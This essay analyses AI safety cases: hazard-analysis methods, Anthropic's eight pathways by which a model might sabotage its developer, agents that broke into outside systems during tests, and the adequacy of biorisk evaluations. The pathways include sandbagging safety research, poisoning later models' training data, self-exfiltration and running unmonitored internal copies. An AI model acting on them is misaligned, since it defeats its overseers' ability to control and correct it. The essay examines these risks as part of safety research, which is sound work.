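In FMEA, analysts go through a system part by part and ask how each part could fail, what would happen then, and how serious that would be. In a pump, the seal might leak, the valve might stick or the motor might stop. Working from a list of parts keeps analysts from forgetting one. The method can also be applied to the filters, access controls and monitoring software around an AI model. It is much less useful for the model itself, because training doesn't produce a list of parts to work from.

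STPA, which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, looks at control instead of parts. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent. Then they draw a diagram of who or what controls the process, including the instructions that each controller gives and the feedback it receives. For each instruction, they ask whether it could be dangerous in any of four ways:

- the controller does not give it
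- the controller gives it when it should not
- the controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- the controller stops it too soon or continues it for too long

Suppose a company tests an AI agent in a supposedly isolated environment, and one instruction is to block the environment's internet access. Using the four questions, the analyst asks what would happen if the testers forgot to block it, blocked it only after the agent had started, or temporarily lifted the block to install software. The analyst finds these routes without imagining why an agent would want to reach the internet. This is a considerable advantage over a list of scenarios, since each scenario usually begins with somebody imagining a motive.

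The result is still complete only relative to the diagram. If the analysts leave out the contractor who maintains the test environment, they will also miss whatever that contractor might do wrong. The method also suits a company's own operations better than it suits misuse, because a company can describe how it controls its testers and models but has little control over a criminal, and none over one who has downloaded the weights.

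Feakins and colleagues find the problem even earlier. Everything else in safety engineering depends on identifying the hazards, but they think it is currently unclear which hazardous events a developer of advanced AI should identify, or who should decide. They recommend borrowing practices from other industries, such as keeping a hazard log, a running record of known hazards and what the organisation is doing about each. Those industries also openly accept some residual risk, the risk left after all reasonable steps to reduce it. Whoever is responsible must decide whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it.

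This is probably the most realistic reply to the completeness objection, because it accepts that no list can be shown complete. Nuclear and aviation engineers have not proved that their lists of hazards are complete either. They keep looking, record what they find and decide how much risk to tolerate. But part of their confidence comes from decades of operating records that show what they used to miss. Touzet and colleagues stress that little historical data of this kind exists for AI.

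Leveson has also criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She thinks analysts should try to show that the system is unsafe. For a list of routes, this would mean giving the search to a team that gets credit for every missing route it finds. That team would have a reason to keep searching after the list looked long enough to defend. Feakins and colleagues have a similar worry about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a document that confirms a decision somebody has already made.

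Following Leveson's advice would make a failed search better evidence, because the searchers would have wanted to succeed. The improvement depends on how good they are at finding routes. An organiser could test this by withholding some known routes from the team and counting how many it rediscovers. But a team that rediscovers most of them might still be poor at finding routes nobody has thought of.

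### Counting what two teams find

Both Balesni et al. and Goemans et al. recommend bringing in outside experts. Besides adding routes to the list, outsiders can help estimate how many are still missing. Software engineers estimate how many faults a code inspection has missed using capture-recapture, a method biologists developed for counting animals. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back. If half of the next catch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish.

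Suppose two teams separately list the routes to some harm. Team 1 lists 12, team 2 lists 10, and 8 routes are on both lists. Team 2 found 8 of team 1's 12 routes, or two thirds of them. If it also found two thirds of all the routes there are, then its 10 routes are two thirds of 15. In general, if the lists have $n_1$ and $n_2$ routes, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{8} = 15$$

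Together, the teams found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different routes, so the estimate is that one is missing.

The numbers are small, so the estimate is rough even under ideal conditions. If there were 21 routes and each team had picked its routes independently and at random, the lists would still share 8 or more about 6% of the time. It would take an unlucky but not extraordinary coincidence for seven routes to be missing instead of one.

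A more serious problem is that the method assumes the teams are independent, and teams of experts are not. They read the same papers, study the same past attacks and often trained at the same institutions. Suppose the published literature contains enough information to find 15 routes, and both teams work from it. Team 1 finds 80% of these routes and team 2 finds two thirds. On average, the teams will list 12 and 10 routes with 8 in common, as before, and the estimate will be 15. Now suppose there are also five routes, or even fifty, that the literature doesn't mention. The teams' lists won't change, so the estimate will still be 15.

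The estimate is too low even if the blind spot is only partial. Suppose there are 20 routes, 10 obvious and 10 obscure, and each team finds each obvious route with probability 0.9 and each obscure one with probability 0.1. On average, each team lists 9 obvious routes and 1 obscure one, and the two lists share 8.2 routes, nearly all of them obvious. The estimate is then about (10 × 10) ÷ 8.2 = 12.2 routes. Together the teams will have found 11.8 different routes, so almost none will seem to be missing, when about eight are.

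It helps to choose teams with different backgrounds, such as laboratory scientists and police investigators. Their lists may overlap less than chance would predict, which makes the estimate of the total number of routes too high. For a safety argument, an overestimate is better than an underestimate. The organiser also has to keep the second team from seeing the first team's list. But no choice of teams helps with a route that neither would ever find.

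Unlike the number of faults in a program under inspection, the number of routes can also grow, because a new tool can open a new route the day after the teams finish. The estimate also doesn't account for how easy each route is, and a route that both teams missed might be the easiest.

The method is therefore much better at showing that a list is incomplete than at showing that it is complete. If the two teams had found only 3 routes in common, the estimate would have been 40 routes, of which they would have found just 19, and no developer could reasonably call that list complete. But a large overlap might mean either that the list is nearly complete or that both teams looked in the same places.

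### Anthropic's eight pathways

Anthropic's February 2026 report shows how one developer handles the problem. Its section on sabotage assesses the risk that a model such as Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable, uses its access inside an organisation to do damage there that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The report lists eight pathways. For each, Anthropic describes how many misaligned actions the model would have to take and how difficult they would be, then rates the factors that make the pathway unlikely.

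| Pathway | Actions needed | Model's lack of inclination | Monitoring and related safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately doing safety research badly in many small ways | Many, simple | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging carefully chosen safety research | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Planting security flaws for later models to use | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | Moderate in number and complexity | Strong | Moderate |
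| Copying itself to an outside server and operating there | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Running an unmonitored copy inside the company | Moderate in number, complex | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Distorting the decisions of major governments | Many, moderately complex | Strong | Weak |

Anthropic calls its list of eight pathways "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each one would give reasonably high assurance overall. It also says that misaligned behaviour could lead to catastrophe in many other ways, and that it doesn't believe people understand the space of such risks deeply. It claims only that the eight pathways, together with others that involve similar risk factors and that similar measures would address, cover "the vast majority of relevant risk", and it declines to argue that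 the list is sufficient.

This is a more careful claim than completeness. If the measures that block the listed pathways would also block the unlisted ones, it does not matter that the list is short. The table suggests that protection on unlisted pathways would depend mainly on the model's lack of inclination to do harm, which counts as a strong or moderate factor in all eight listed pathways, while monitoring is weak in three. If Anthropic is wrong about the model's inclinations, its case therefore weakens on every pathway at once, including the unlisted ones. Anthropic acknowledges that a substantial change in its findings about the model's alignment could substantially increase the risk.

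The word "similar" also makes the claim difficult to check. An unlisted pathway counts as covered if similar measures would address it, so finding a ninth pathway would not refute the claim. A critic would have to find one that the measures fail to stop. Anthropic could test the claim by asking outsiders to invent pathways without seeing the list and then checking whether its monitoring catches them.

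Even if the claim is true, "the vast majority" may not be enough. Suppose the claim covers 95% of the original risk, and the measures make that part a hundred times smaller, or 0.95% of the original total. The other 5% is unchanged and now makes up about 84% of the remaining risk. Making the measures ten times better would only reduce the remaining risk from 5.95% to about 5.1% of the original total. Anthropic does not give numbers like these, and it describes the overall risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible".

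Anthropic's case rests mostly on what the model is inclined to do rather than on inability. Limits on the model's abilities usually play a supporting role, for example by making it unlikely that the model could hide its behaviour from monitors. But an argument from inclination has the same completeness problem, because a developer that relies on good behaviour still has to decide which kinds of bad behaviour to look for.

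### Agents that reached outside systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents undergoing cybersecurity tests had broken into outside organisations' computer systems. These incidents are a rare chance to compare published lists of routes with what happened later.

The general idea had been listed long before. One scenario that Balesni and colleagues described in 2024 was an AI system that disables the controls on it or copies its weights to servers that it controls. But that scenario is set in a company using the system for its own research, not testing it. In their scenario about tests, a system deliberately underperforms to look safer than it is. Goemans and colleagues modeled risks from human attackers who use a model, and left threats from AI systems acting by themselves to future research, calling such capabilities speculative.

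Anthropic's list of February 2026 was the most recent and most detailed of these, but none of its eight pathways expressly describes an agent that enters somebody else's systems during a test. The closest describes a model that copies itself to an outside server, where it might steal computing power, but the report defines sabotage as tampering with the systems or decisions of the organisation in which the model is working.

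Whether the incidents were on the lists therefore depends on how finely one divides the routes. The lists included "an AI agent gets out of its confinement" but not "an agent under test breaks into another organisation". In Anthropic's defence, its list concerns routes to catastrophe, and a list that named every variation would be too long to use. Balesni and colleagues have a similar defence, since they said their list was not exhaustive.

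The finer description matters because it determines what people check. Someone worried about a model escaping while it does research inside the company will check the monitoring of employees' coding tools and the protection of the weights, while someone worried about an agent escaping from a test will check whether the test environment is really cut off from the internet. The STPA questions about blocking access would have led an analyst to the second concern, although this is easy to say in hindsight.

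Anthropic's report did assess a version of its model that it had trained to refuse fewer requests, which it uses in tests of dangerous capabilities. It said that it did not generally give such versions opportunities for sabotage comparable to those of its main models, and that its primary concern was that they might deliberately underperform. Inability arguments depend on tests of dangerous capabilities, in which developers encourage a model to attempt things they would normally prevent. If the test environment is not properly isolated, the test itself is a route to harm that a list of what could go wrong after release would omit.

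## The case that the tested capabilities are too few or the wrong ones

Some critics accept that developers can argue against a harm by showing that a model lacks a necessary capability, but think developers test too few capabilities. This complaint is easier to act on than the complaint of incompleteness, because a critic who thinks a test is missing can usually name it.

A developer can safely leave a capability untested if every route to harm requires at least one of the tested ones, but not if the attackers most likely to succeed don't need the model to have any of them. The omission also matters once the model has shown the tested capabilities, because the developer then has to find another necessary capability that the model lacks. Tests for biological risk have run into both problems.

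### Tests of written knowledge

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) compared what eight developers had published about their biological tests. Anthropic reported ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4, Google DeepMind five for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI four for o3 and o4-mini. Meta reported testing Llama 4 but gave almost no details. Ho and Berg found no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any biological tests.

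Many of the tests were benchmarks, sets of questions that a computer can mark. These made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Three were especially common:

- **WMDP** asks about hazardous science, often in the style of a textbook quiz.
- **LAB-Bench** covers general biology research. In one part, the model has to find an error that the test's makers added to a published laboratory protocol, although a real attacker could look up the correct version.
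- **The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT)** asks how to fix problems in virology experiments. Expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

Ho and Berg consider VCT by far the most informative of the three, because it targets practical knowledge that people rarely write down. It was also the only one on which models had not come close to full marks. The best model scored 43.8%, about twice the experts' score. On most public benchmarks, models had gone from below expert level in early 2023 to clearly above it by mid-2025.

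A saturated benchmark is nearly useless for an inability argument. As Ho and Berg point out, a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a model with a high score may be dangerous or may just be good at exams. Once models pass, developers have to rely on their other tests, and Ho and Berg could not judge most of those because developers had published so little about them. In one Anthropic trial, for example, participants drafted a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, and one of the thresholds for significant risk was five times that baseline. That would be 125%, which is possible only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic had not published the range.

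Even so, the trial was unusual in involving people. Of the seven developers listed in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic had reported such a trial. Anthropic's trial had eight to ten people in each group and lasted up to two days. The participants produced documents, so the trial measured planning.

Written tests are popular because they are cheap, safe and easy to repeat on each new model, but their names can suggest that they cover more than they do. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, a safety report on the model of that name, lists a set of written questions about faulty protocols under "wet lab capabilities". *BioTIER* (2026) describes existing biosecurity benchmarks as often "small or narrow in scope". According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), accuracy on written or simulated tasks may not predict how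 well someone would do in a laboratory. The review also cites SPIKE-Bench, a test which found that a model's refusals were a poor guide to how risky its protein sequences were.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use weapons such as pandemic pathogens. The company called this a precaution because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could give such help, though it did not claim that the model could.

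Ho and Berg concluded that the existing tests were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, but they still thought Anthropic was "largely justified". These judgements are consistent if the developer has the burden of proof, as it does in a safety case. The inability argument had failed because the tests no longer showed that Opus 4 was incapable, even though they had not shown that it was dangerous.

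A sceptic could reply that an amateur would still lack hands-on skill and a well-equipped laboratory, and that this was enough to rule out the harm. Ho and Berg agree that the tests barely covered either obstacle, but note that many people already have access to laboratories. To rule out the harm on these grounds, Anthropic would have needed evidence that the obstacles would stop the people it was worried about and that the model could not help overcome them.

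### Skilled people, specialised tools and more frequent attacks

Another complaint is that developers worry mainly about novices. According to WDBO, a US radio station, Anthropic has said that the safeguards on its 2025 models were mostly meant to keep novices from recreating known bioweapons. It considered those models far too weak to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but said the evidence was no longer certain for its current models. In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model) titled *Claude Fable 5*, which stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

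Conclusions about novices remain useful if readers don't extend them to more skilled people. Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5's uplift as limited for people "who otherwise lack the ability" to develop chemical or biological weapons. This description does not cover a trained person who has most of the necessary abilities and needs help with one.

Testing a language model by itself also leaves out specialised tools, such as AI models that predict the shape of proteins or design new ones. Ho and Berg suggest that language models mostly spread existing abilities to more people, while design tools may do more to make the worst harms worse. An attacker can use a language model to help operate the specialised tools. Trained scientists are best placed to do this, so a developer who tests only novices is likely to miss the risk from tools as well.

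Like the tiers in the cyber template, a threshold based on new abilities can miss an increase in the number of attacks. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyber if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. A model that let criminals run a thousand ordinary scams instead of ten would not meet this definition, although OpenAI's lower High level does consider scale.

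A model that doubled the number of people able to make a known pathogen might double the expected number of attacks, even without enabling any new kind of weapon.

### Meta's account of its own gaps

Some developers now acknowledge that their tests cover only some of the relevant capabilities. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assesses a coding model whose weights Meta has published. Its biological tests cover knowledge and experimental design, and Meta acknowledges that they are "not comprehensive" across the capabilities that could help in practice. For cyber, Meta lists long, coordinated multi-stage attacks, cloud systems and the ability to deal with deception as under-tested, and says that it did not measure performance in a realistic company network. Meta also did not fine-tune the model for malicious purposes, which anyone with the weights could do.

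Meta concludes that the model adds little to the risk that already exists, and it does not need all of these tests to support that conclusion. It found that the model generally did no better than three others that anyone can download. On text questions from VCT, the model scored 23.8%, compared with 22% for human experts and between 25.7% and 40.7% for the other models. Matching the experts would be a problem for an inability argument, but it does not undermine a claim that people can already get the same help elsewhere.

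Missing tests can still weaken this kind of comparison, since a model that ranks low overall may excel in one narrow area. Meta's model is specialized for code, so it might be better than the others at the long, realistic cyber tasks that Meta did not test.

### What the 2026 system cards added

Anthropic's biological tests have become broader since 2025. The left column below is from its 2025 *System card* for Claude Opus 4, and the right column is from its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

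| What the tests cover | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| General biology and hazardous knowledge questions | Yes | No longer in the list |
| Virology questions with images | Yes | Yes |
| Long virology tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | Yes | Yes, but Anthropic plans to drop it |
| Designing biological sequences | Short computational tasks | Longer tasks, with scores from 57 human participants |
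| People working with the model | Planning trial, expert red teaming | Red teaming by experts and non-experts, exercise for generalists and specialists |
| Physical laboratory work | No | No |

Red teaming here means deliberately trying to get dangerous help from the model. The newer tests provide much more evidence about skilled users, and Anthropic has separate thresholds for people with basic training and for well-resourced teams. It also tests the model together with ESM-2, a specialised protein model. Neither list includes physical laboratory work.

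The exercise for generalists and specialists tested whether a model can replace specialist knowledge. Five biologists with PhDs, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered pathogen. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three did not. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concluded that generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. That is plausible, but there were only five teams, and no group attempted the task without the model, so it is hard to say how much the model contributed. Seven of nine participants did say the task would have been impossible without it.

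Narrow tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology tests. Anthropic then gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 for a harmless project, designing 30 proteins that would attach to one target and ignore a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. In one attempt, Opus 5 delivered 17 after dropping the requirement to ignore the second protein, and in another it delivered nothing because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are too few to show how often this happens, but they exposed a weakness the shorter tests had missed.

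### The argument that attackers do not lack information

The opposite criticism is that developers measure capabilities that attackers can already get elsewhere, so a model can do very well on the tests and add little risk. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviews the published experiments on whether language models help people plan a biological attack. One experiment, with students, had no comparison group using only the internet. Studies by the research organisation RAND, with 45 participants, and OpenAI, with 100, had such groups, and neither found a statistically significant advantage from adding a language model. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 but did not make clear whether it was statistically significant.

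From this, Peppin and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk. The experiments cannot support that conclusion for today's models, which are far more capable. Even at the time, a study of 45 people could easily have missed a moderate effect. Peppin and colleagues note that the RAND study presented its findings as exploratory.

Their other argument applies however good the models were. An attacker who has an idea and information still has to produce a biological agent, test it and spread it before any harm happens. OpenAI had conceded in its own study that "information access alone is insufficient to create a biological threat". Peppin and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. If those are what attackers lack, better information makes little difference.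 Peppin and colleagues recommend analysing the whole chain from intention to harm and paying more attention to models built specifically for biology.

This reassurance is also an inability argument: most attackers lack the skills and materials, and a language model cannot supply them. Peppin and colleagues knew of no study connecting access to information with the later steps, so evidence that models cannot help with those steps was missing too. They call it irresponsible to dismiss the possibility that AI could increase biological risk.

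### A novice and a trained scientist

Both criticisms depend on which capability a particular attacker is most likely to lack. Suppose a harm requires published information, practical laboratory ability (including access to a laboratory), and specialist judgement about problems outside the attacker's own field. The table gives an invented probability that the attacker meets each requirement, assuming they have met those above it, so the chance of meeting all three is the product of these probabilities.

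| Requirement | Novice alone | Novice with model | Scientist alone | Scientist with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published information | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Practical laboratory ability | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Specialist judgement | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Overall chance | 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 0.072 | 0.36 |

The model improves the scientist's judgement more than the novice's because a user has to notice when its advice is wrong. Similarly, in Anthropic's red teaming, people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward.

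The novice mainly lacks laboratory ability. A developer who tests the model's knowledge will find it excellent and may be alarmed, but the novice's chance of success is still below one in a thousand. Even perfect information and judgement could not raise that chance above one in a hundred. Peppin and colleagues would be right to say that the knowledge test measured the wrong thing.

The scientist has the information and the laboratory, and mainly lacks specialist judgement. A knowledge test does not reveal the danger, because the model adds nothing to the scientist's information. Yet the model raises the scientist's chance of success from 7% to 36%. In this case, the critics who call the tests too narrow would be right. If the model had done badly on the knowledge test, the mistake would be worse, because the developer might have declared the model safe even though it helped the scientist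 just as much.

The measure a developer uses also affects which group seems more worrying. The model makes the novice eight times as likely to succeed and the scientist only five times as likely, so a developer who compares multiples will worry more about novices. But the model adds 0.288 to the scientist's chance of success and 0.0007 to the novice's. Over 400 novices would have to make an attempt for every scientist before the model added as many successful attacks through novices as through scientists. Nobody has reliable figures for that ratio, and a developer who concentrates on novices is implicitly assuming that it is high.

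Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is close to the right one because it is based on what a well-resourced team lacks. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that Anthropic considers the main barrier for such a team. The threshold is sound only if expertise is in fact the main barrier and replacing experts is the form of help that matters. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, calls replacing experts a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic now considers only that one.

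According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the earlier wording covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors. Anthropic has said that its models may do this but do not meet the new threshold. The example of the invented scientist shows why the change matters. A model that raises the chance of good specialist judgement from 0.1 to 0.5 makes success five times as likely, even though it does not replace a specialist, who might raise that chance to 0.95.

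### Tests as early warnings

Developers can reply that narrow tests are meant to give early warning. Anthropic describes its two tests of sequence design and prediction as early indicators, "necessary but insufficient" for the abilities that would be dangerous, and describes its automated tests as a whole similarly. On this view, a test succeeds if it prompts a developer to add safeguards in time, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, even if the model later turns out to be harmless.

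This is a good answer to the complaint that passing a test does not prove a model is dangerous. But a developer still needs other evidence once a model has passed, and the strongest models already have. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. It also scored 0.58 on VCT, against an expert average of 0.221, and exceeded at least one of the company's thresholds for notable capability on each of the sequence tests. Anthropic's claim that the model cannot replace scarce specialists therefore rests largely on weaknesses that people noticed while using it, such as a lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgement.

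*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 card, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but notes that the conclusion may depend on fewer than ten experts. Only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons; two rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it zero. The reviewers also object that no outside group checked the conclusion before release. In this case, broader tests of the right capabilities relied on a few people's judgement, which is harder to repeat or verify than a benchmark score.

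Calling a capability necessary is also a strong claim, because a test gives reliable early warning only if every dangerous model would pass it before becoming dangerous. Anthropic says that predicting the properties of viral shells is a necessary part of a campaign to design them. Even if the campaign needs these predictions, the language model may not have to make them, because the attacker could get them from a specialised tool and use the language model for everything else. The language model could then fail the test and still give the attacker the help they needed.

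## Whether hands-on laboratory skill is a real bottleneck for biological weapons

If every route to a biological weapon requires laboratory skill that comes only with practice, a model that produces only text cannot enable a beginner to make one, however much biological knowledge the model has. Lacking that skill would stop an attacker just as lacking fissile material prevents a nuclear explosion, and a developer could rule out harm from such attackers without testing the model's knowledge.

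The bottleneck claim is that nobody can complete a route to a biological weapon without hands-on laboratory skill, and that an AI model cannot provide that skill. Scholars of past weapons programmes have written mainly about the first part, and AI developers have run experiments on the second.

### Skill that is hard to put into words

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by doing and cannot easily explain. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, a 2026 commentary by a University of Virginia researcher, traces the idea to Friedrich von Hayek and Michael Polanyi. Hayek, an economist, used it in 1945 to describe the local understanding that buyers and sellers act on. Polanyi argued in 1966 that science depends on know-how passed on through tradition and practice.

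Olvera's essay *Tacit Knowledge*, written for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, illustrates hands-on skill with pipetting, moving small amounts of liquid with a precise dropper. Written instructions may say to do this gently, but how gently depends on the sample, the instrument and the room. Experienced researchers have a feel for it, while students sometimes need more than fifty attempts. Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by working beside someone skilled.

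Language models learn mostly from documents, which leave out this hands-on knowledge. Many assessments therefore held that the models could add little to the danger. Peppin and colleagues quote a US national security commission, which concluded in January 2024 that the models did not significantly increase the risk, because they offered no information beyond what was already on the internet. Even Anthropic wrote in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that it would worry less if the need for tacit knowledge were enough to stop any novice in a laboratory.

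Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, distinguishes two kinds of tacit knowledge. People could put the first kind into words but usually pass it on in person. The second kind rests on unconscious habit or is too complex to express. A model can supply the first kind if somebody once wrote it down, perhaps in a forum post about a failed experiment. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a test of hazardous knowledge, counts troubleshooting as tacit knowledge but tests it with written questions.

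If "tacit knowledge" means only knowledge that nobody can put into words, then by definition a text model cannot supply it. The open question is how much of the work on a weapon depends on such knowledge.

### What past weapons programmes found hard

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, has made the best historical case that hands-on laboratory skill is a real bottleneck. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compares the programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She interviewed people who had worked in the American and Soviet programmes.

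Ouagrham-Gormley's most telling example in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* is a Soviet anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The plant received extensive protocols and samples from the Russian institute that had designed the weapon, but its staff could not produce it. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the plant's equipment and conditions then took three more years of testing. The plant took five years to achieve production, and its product differed from the original.

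Her explanation is that much of the necessary knowledge belongs to groups. A team that has worked together for years can do things that none of its members could do or describe alone, and that ability tends to disappear when the team splits up. Secrecy makes this worse. Ouagrham-Gormley's journal article, also titled *Barriers to Bioweapons*, found that covert programmes suffer most because hiding restricts the sharing of knowledge.

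Aum Shinrikyo had this problem when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons. The cult had an estimated $1 billion, and its members included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. According to Olvera, it made mistakes at several stages, and when it sprayed what it believed to be anthrax from a rooftop, it harmed nobody.

These cases are strong evidence that even trained people need more than a written recipe, but weaker evidence that beginners could never acquire the skill. The plant at Stepnogorsk eventually succeeded, and the Soviet Union later produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria, according to a newspaper report that Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) cite in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of reviews of the book. The missing knowledge was a bottleneck in the loose sense, since it delayed the Soviet programme for years but didn't stop it.

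Governments also wanted weapons in quantities that a small group might not need, and a process with fewer stages has fewer chances to fail. A commenter on Olvera's essay, who had worked with DNA, thought it exaggerated the skill involved. The commenter attributed Aum's failure to "freakish incompetence" and pointed to the more methodical attack by the Rajneeshee movement in 1984. An anonymous comment carries little authority, but this one is a fair reminder that a history of failed programmes can leave out attackers who chose something easier.

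None of the five programmes had anything like a language model. Unlike a protocol, a language model can suggest why an experiment went wrong. Eden, a historical sociologist, asked in 2016 whether the book's argument would still hold with new gene-editing tools, and how anyone would know.

### Brent and McKelvey's challenge

The most direct attack on the argument is Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, a working paper from June 2025. RAND published the final version that December under almost the same title. Brent and McKelvey say that safety assessments underestimate the danger because they wrongly assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. They also say that the usual benchmarks don't capture how AI can help both beginners and skilled people.

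Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb for his attack in 2011. Breivik had no formal scientific training, but he taught himself a series of difficult chemical syntheses from material he found online, solved unexpected problems, and kept notes that were partly a diary and partly a manual for others. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the laboratory manipulations that animal viruses require. They also review past efforts to document how scientists construct pathogens, which they take as evidence that text can convey how to do such work.

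They use these cases to derive what they call "elements of success", the parts of a technical project that a model can describe in words, such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures. They aim to divide what people call tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and ask whether a model could give guidance on each.

They then held dialogues with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which they treat as a test case for other viruses. They conclude in the working paper that models could already guide a motivated person, and they warn that it may be too late for better benchmarks to make a difference.

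Breivik acquired hands-on skill through months of trial and error, so his case is a good counterexample to the idea that such work needs a teacher, but not to the idea that it needs skill. This is still a serious problem for an inability argument, because an attacker who lacks a capability on the first day may have it a year later. An analyst therefore has to consider how long the attacker is prepared to practise.

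We also can't tell from one success how many people tried something similar and gave up. Explosives also involve chemistry rather than biology. Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that living organisms evolve and react to how people handle them, and Olvera points out that a contaminant in a biological culture multiplies, while a trace impurity in a chemical reaction usually does no harm. Biological steps that look simpler on paper may therefore be harder to get right.

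The dialogues have a different weakness in that nobody followed the instructions. Ouagrham-Gormley responds to this kind of evidence by arguing that even error-free instructions do not confer laboratory skill or the expertise to adapt a procedure to local conditions. Even experts, who can judge a model's advice better than beginners, would have to check it in the laboratory.

Brent and McKelvey are right that much of what people call tacit knowledge can be put into words, but Ouagrham-Gormley is also right that being told how to do something does not mean a person can do it. Settling the disagreement will take experiments that test what beginners can do with a model's help while they work.

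### Written tests and planning trials

The Virology Capabilities Test, designed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is the written test that comes closest to measuring practical knowledge. Test takers choose which of several statements are right. Anthropic reports that Claude went from scoring below expert virologists to scoring comfortably above them within a year.

That result supports Brent and McKelvey on one point, since models can evidently put into words much of what specialists learn from experience. But experts wrote the questions in technical language and had already picked out the relevant facts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that beginners may not know what to ask, or may not recognise an incomplete answer.

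Beginners do gain a lot from models when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 57 novices for a set of benchmarks that included the virology test. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English or philosophy, and the other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program. Access to models made the novices 4.16 times as accurate, according to a comparison of published trials in Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

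Anthropic's planning trials are a little closer to the real threat. In these small trials, which lasted two days, some participants had only the internet and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The Future of Life Institute lists the participants as contractors from two recruitment firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet group, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The internet group averaged 25%, so the Claude groups averaged about 63% and 43%. Anthropic also found substantially fewer critical failures in the plans of people who had Claude. The groups were so small that one or two unusually able participants could noticeably shift an average, but the gap for Opus 4 is large.

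Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran a much bigger planning trial on an Amazon model before its release and came to a different conclusion about biology. Of their 527 participants, 139 worked on a biological scenario. One group planned for six hours with only a search engine, a second had the model from the start, and a third made a plan without the model and then had four hours to revise it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

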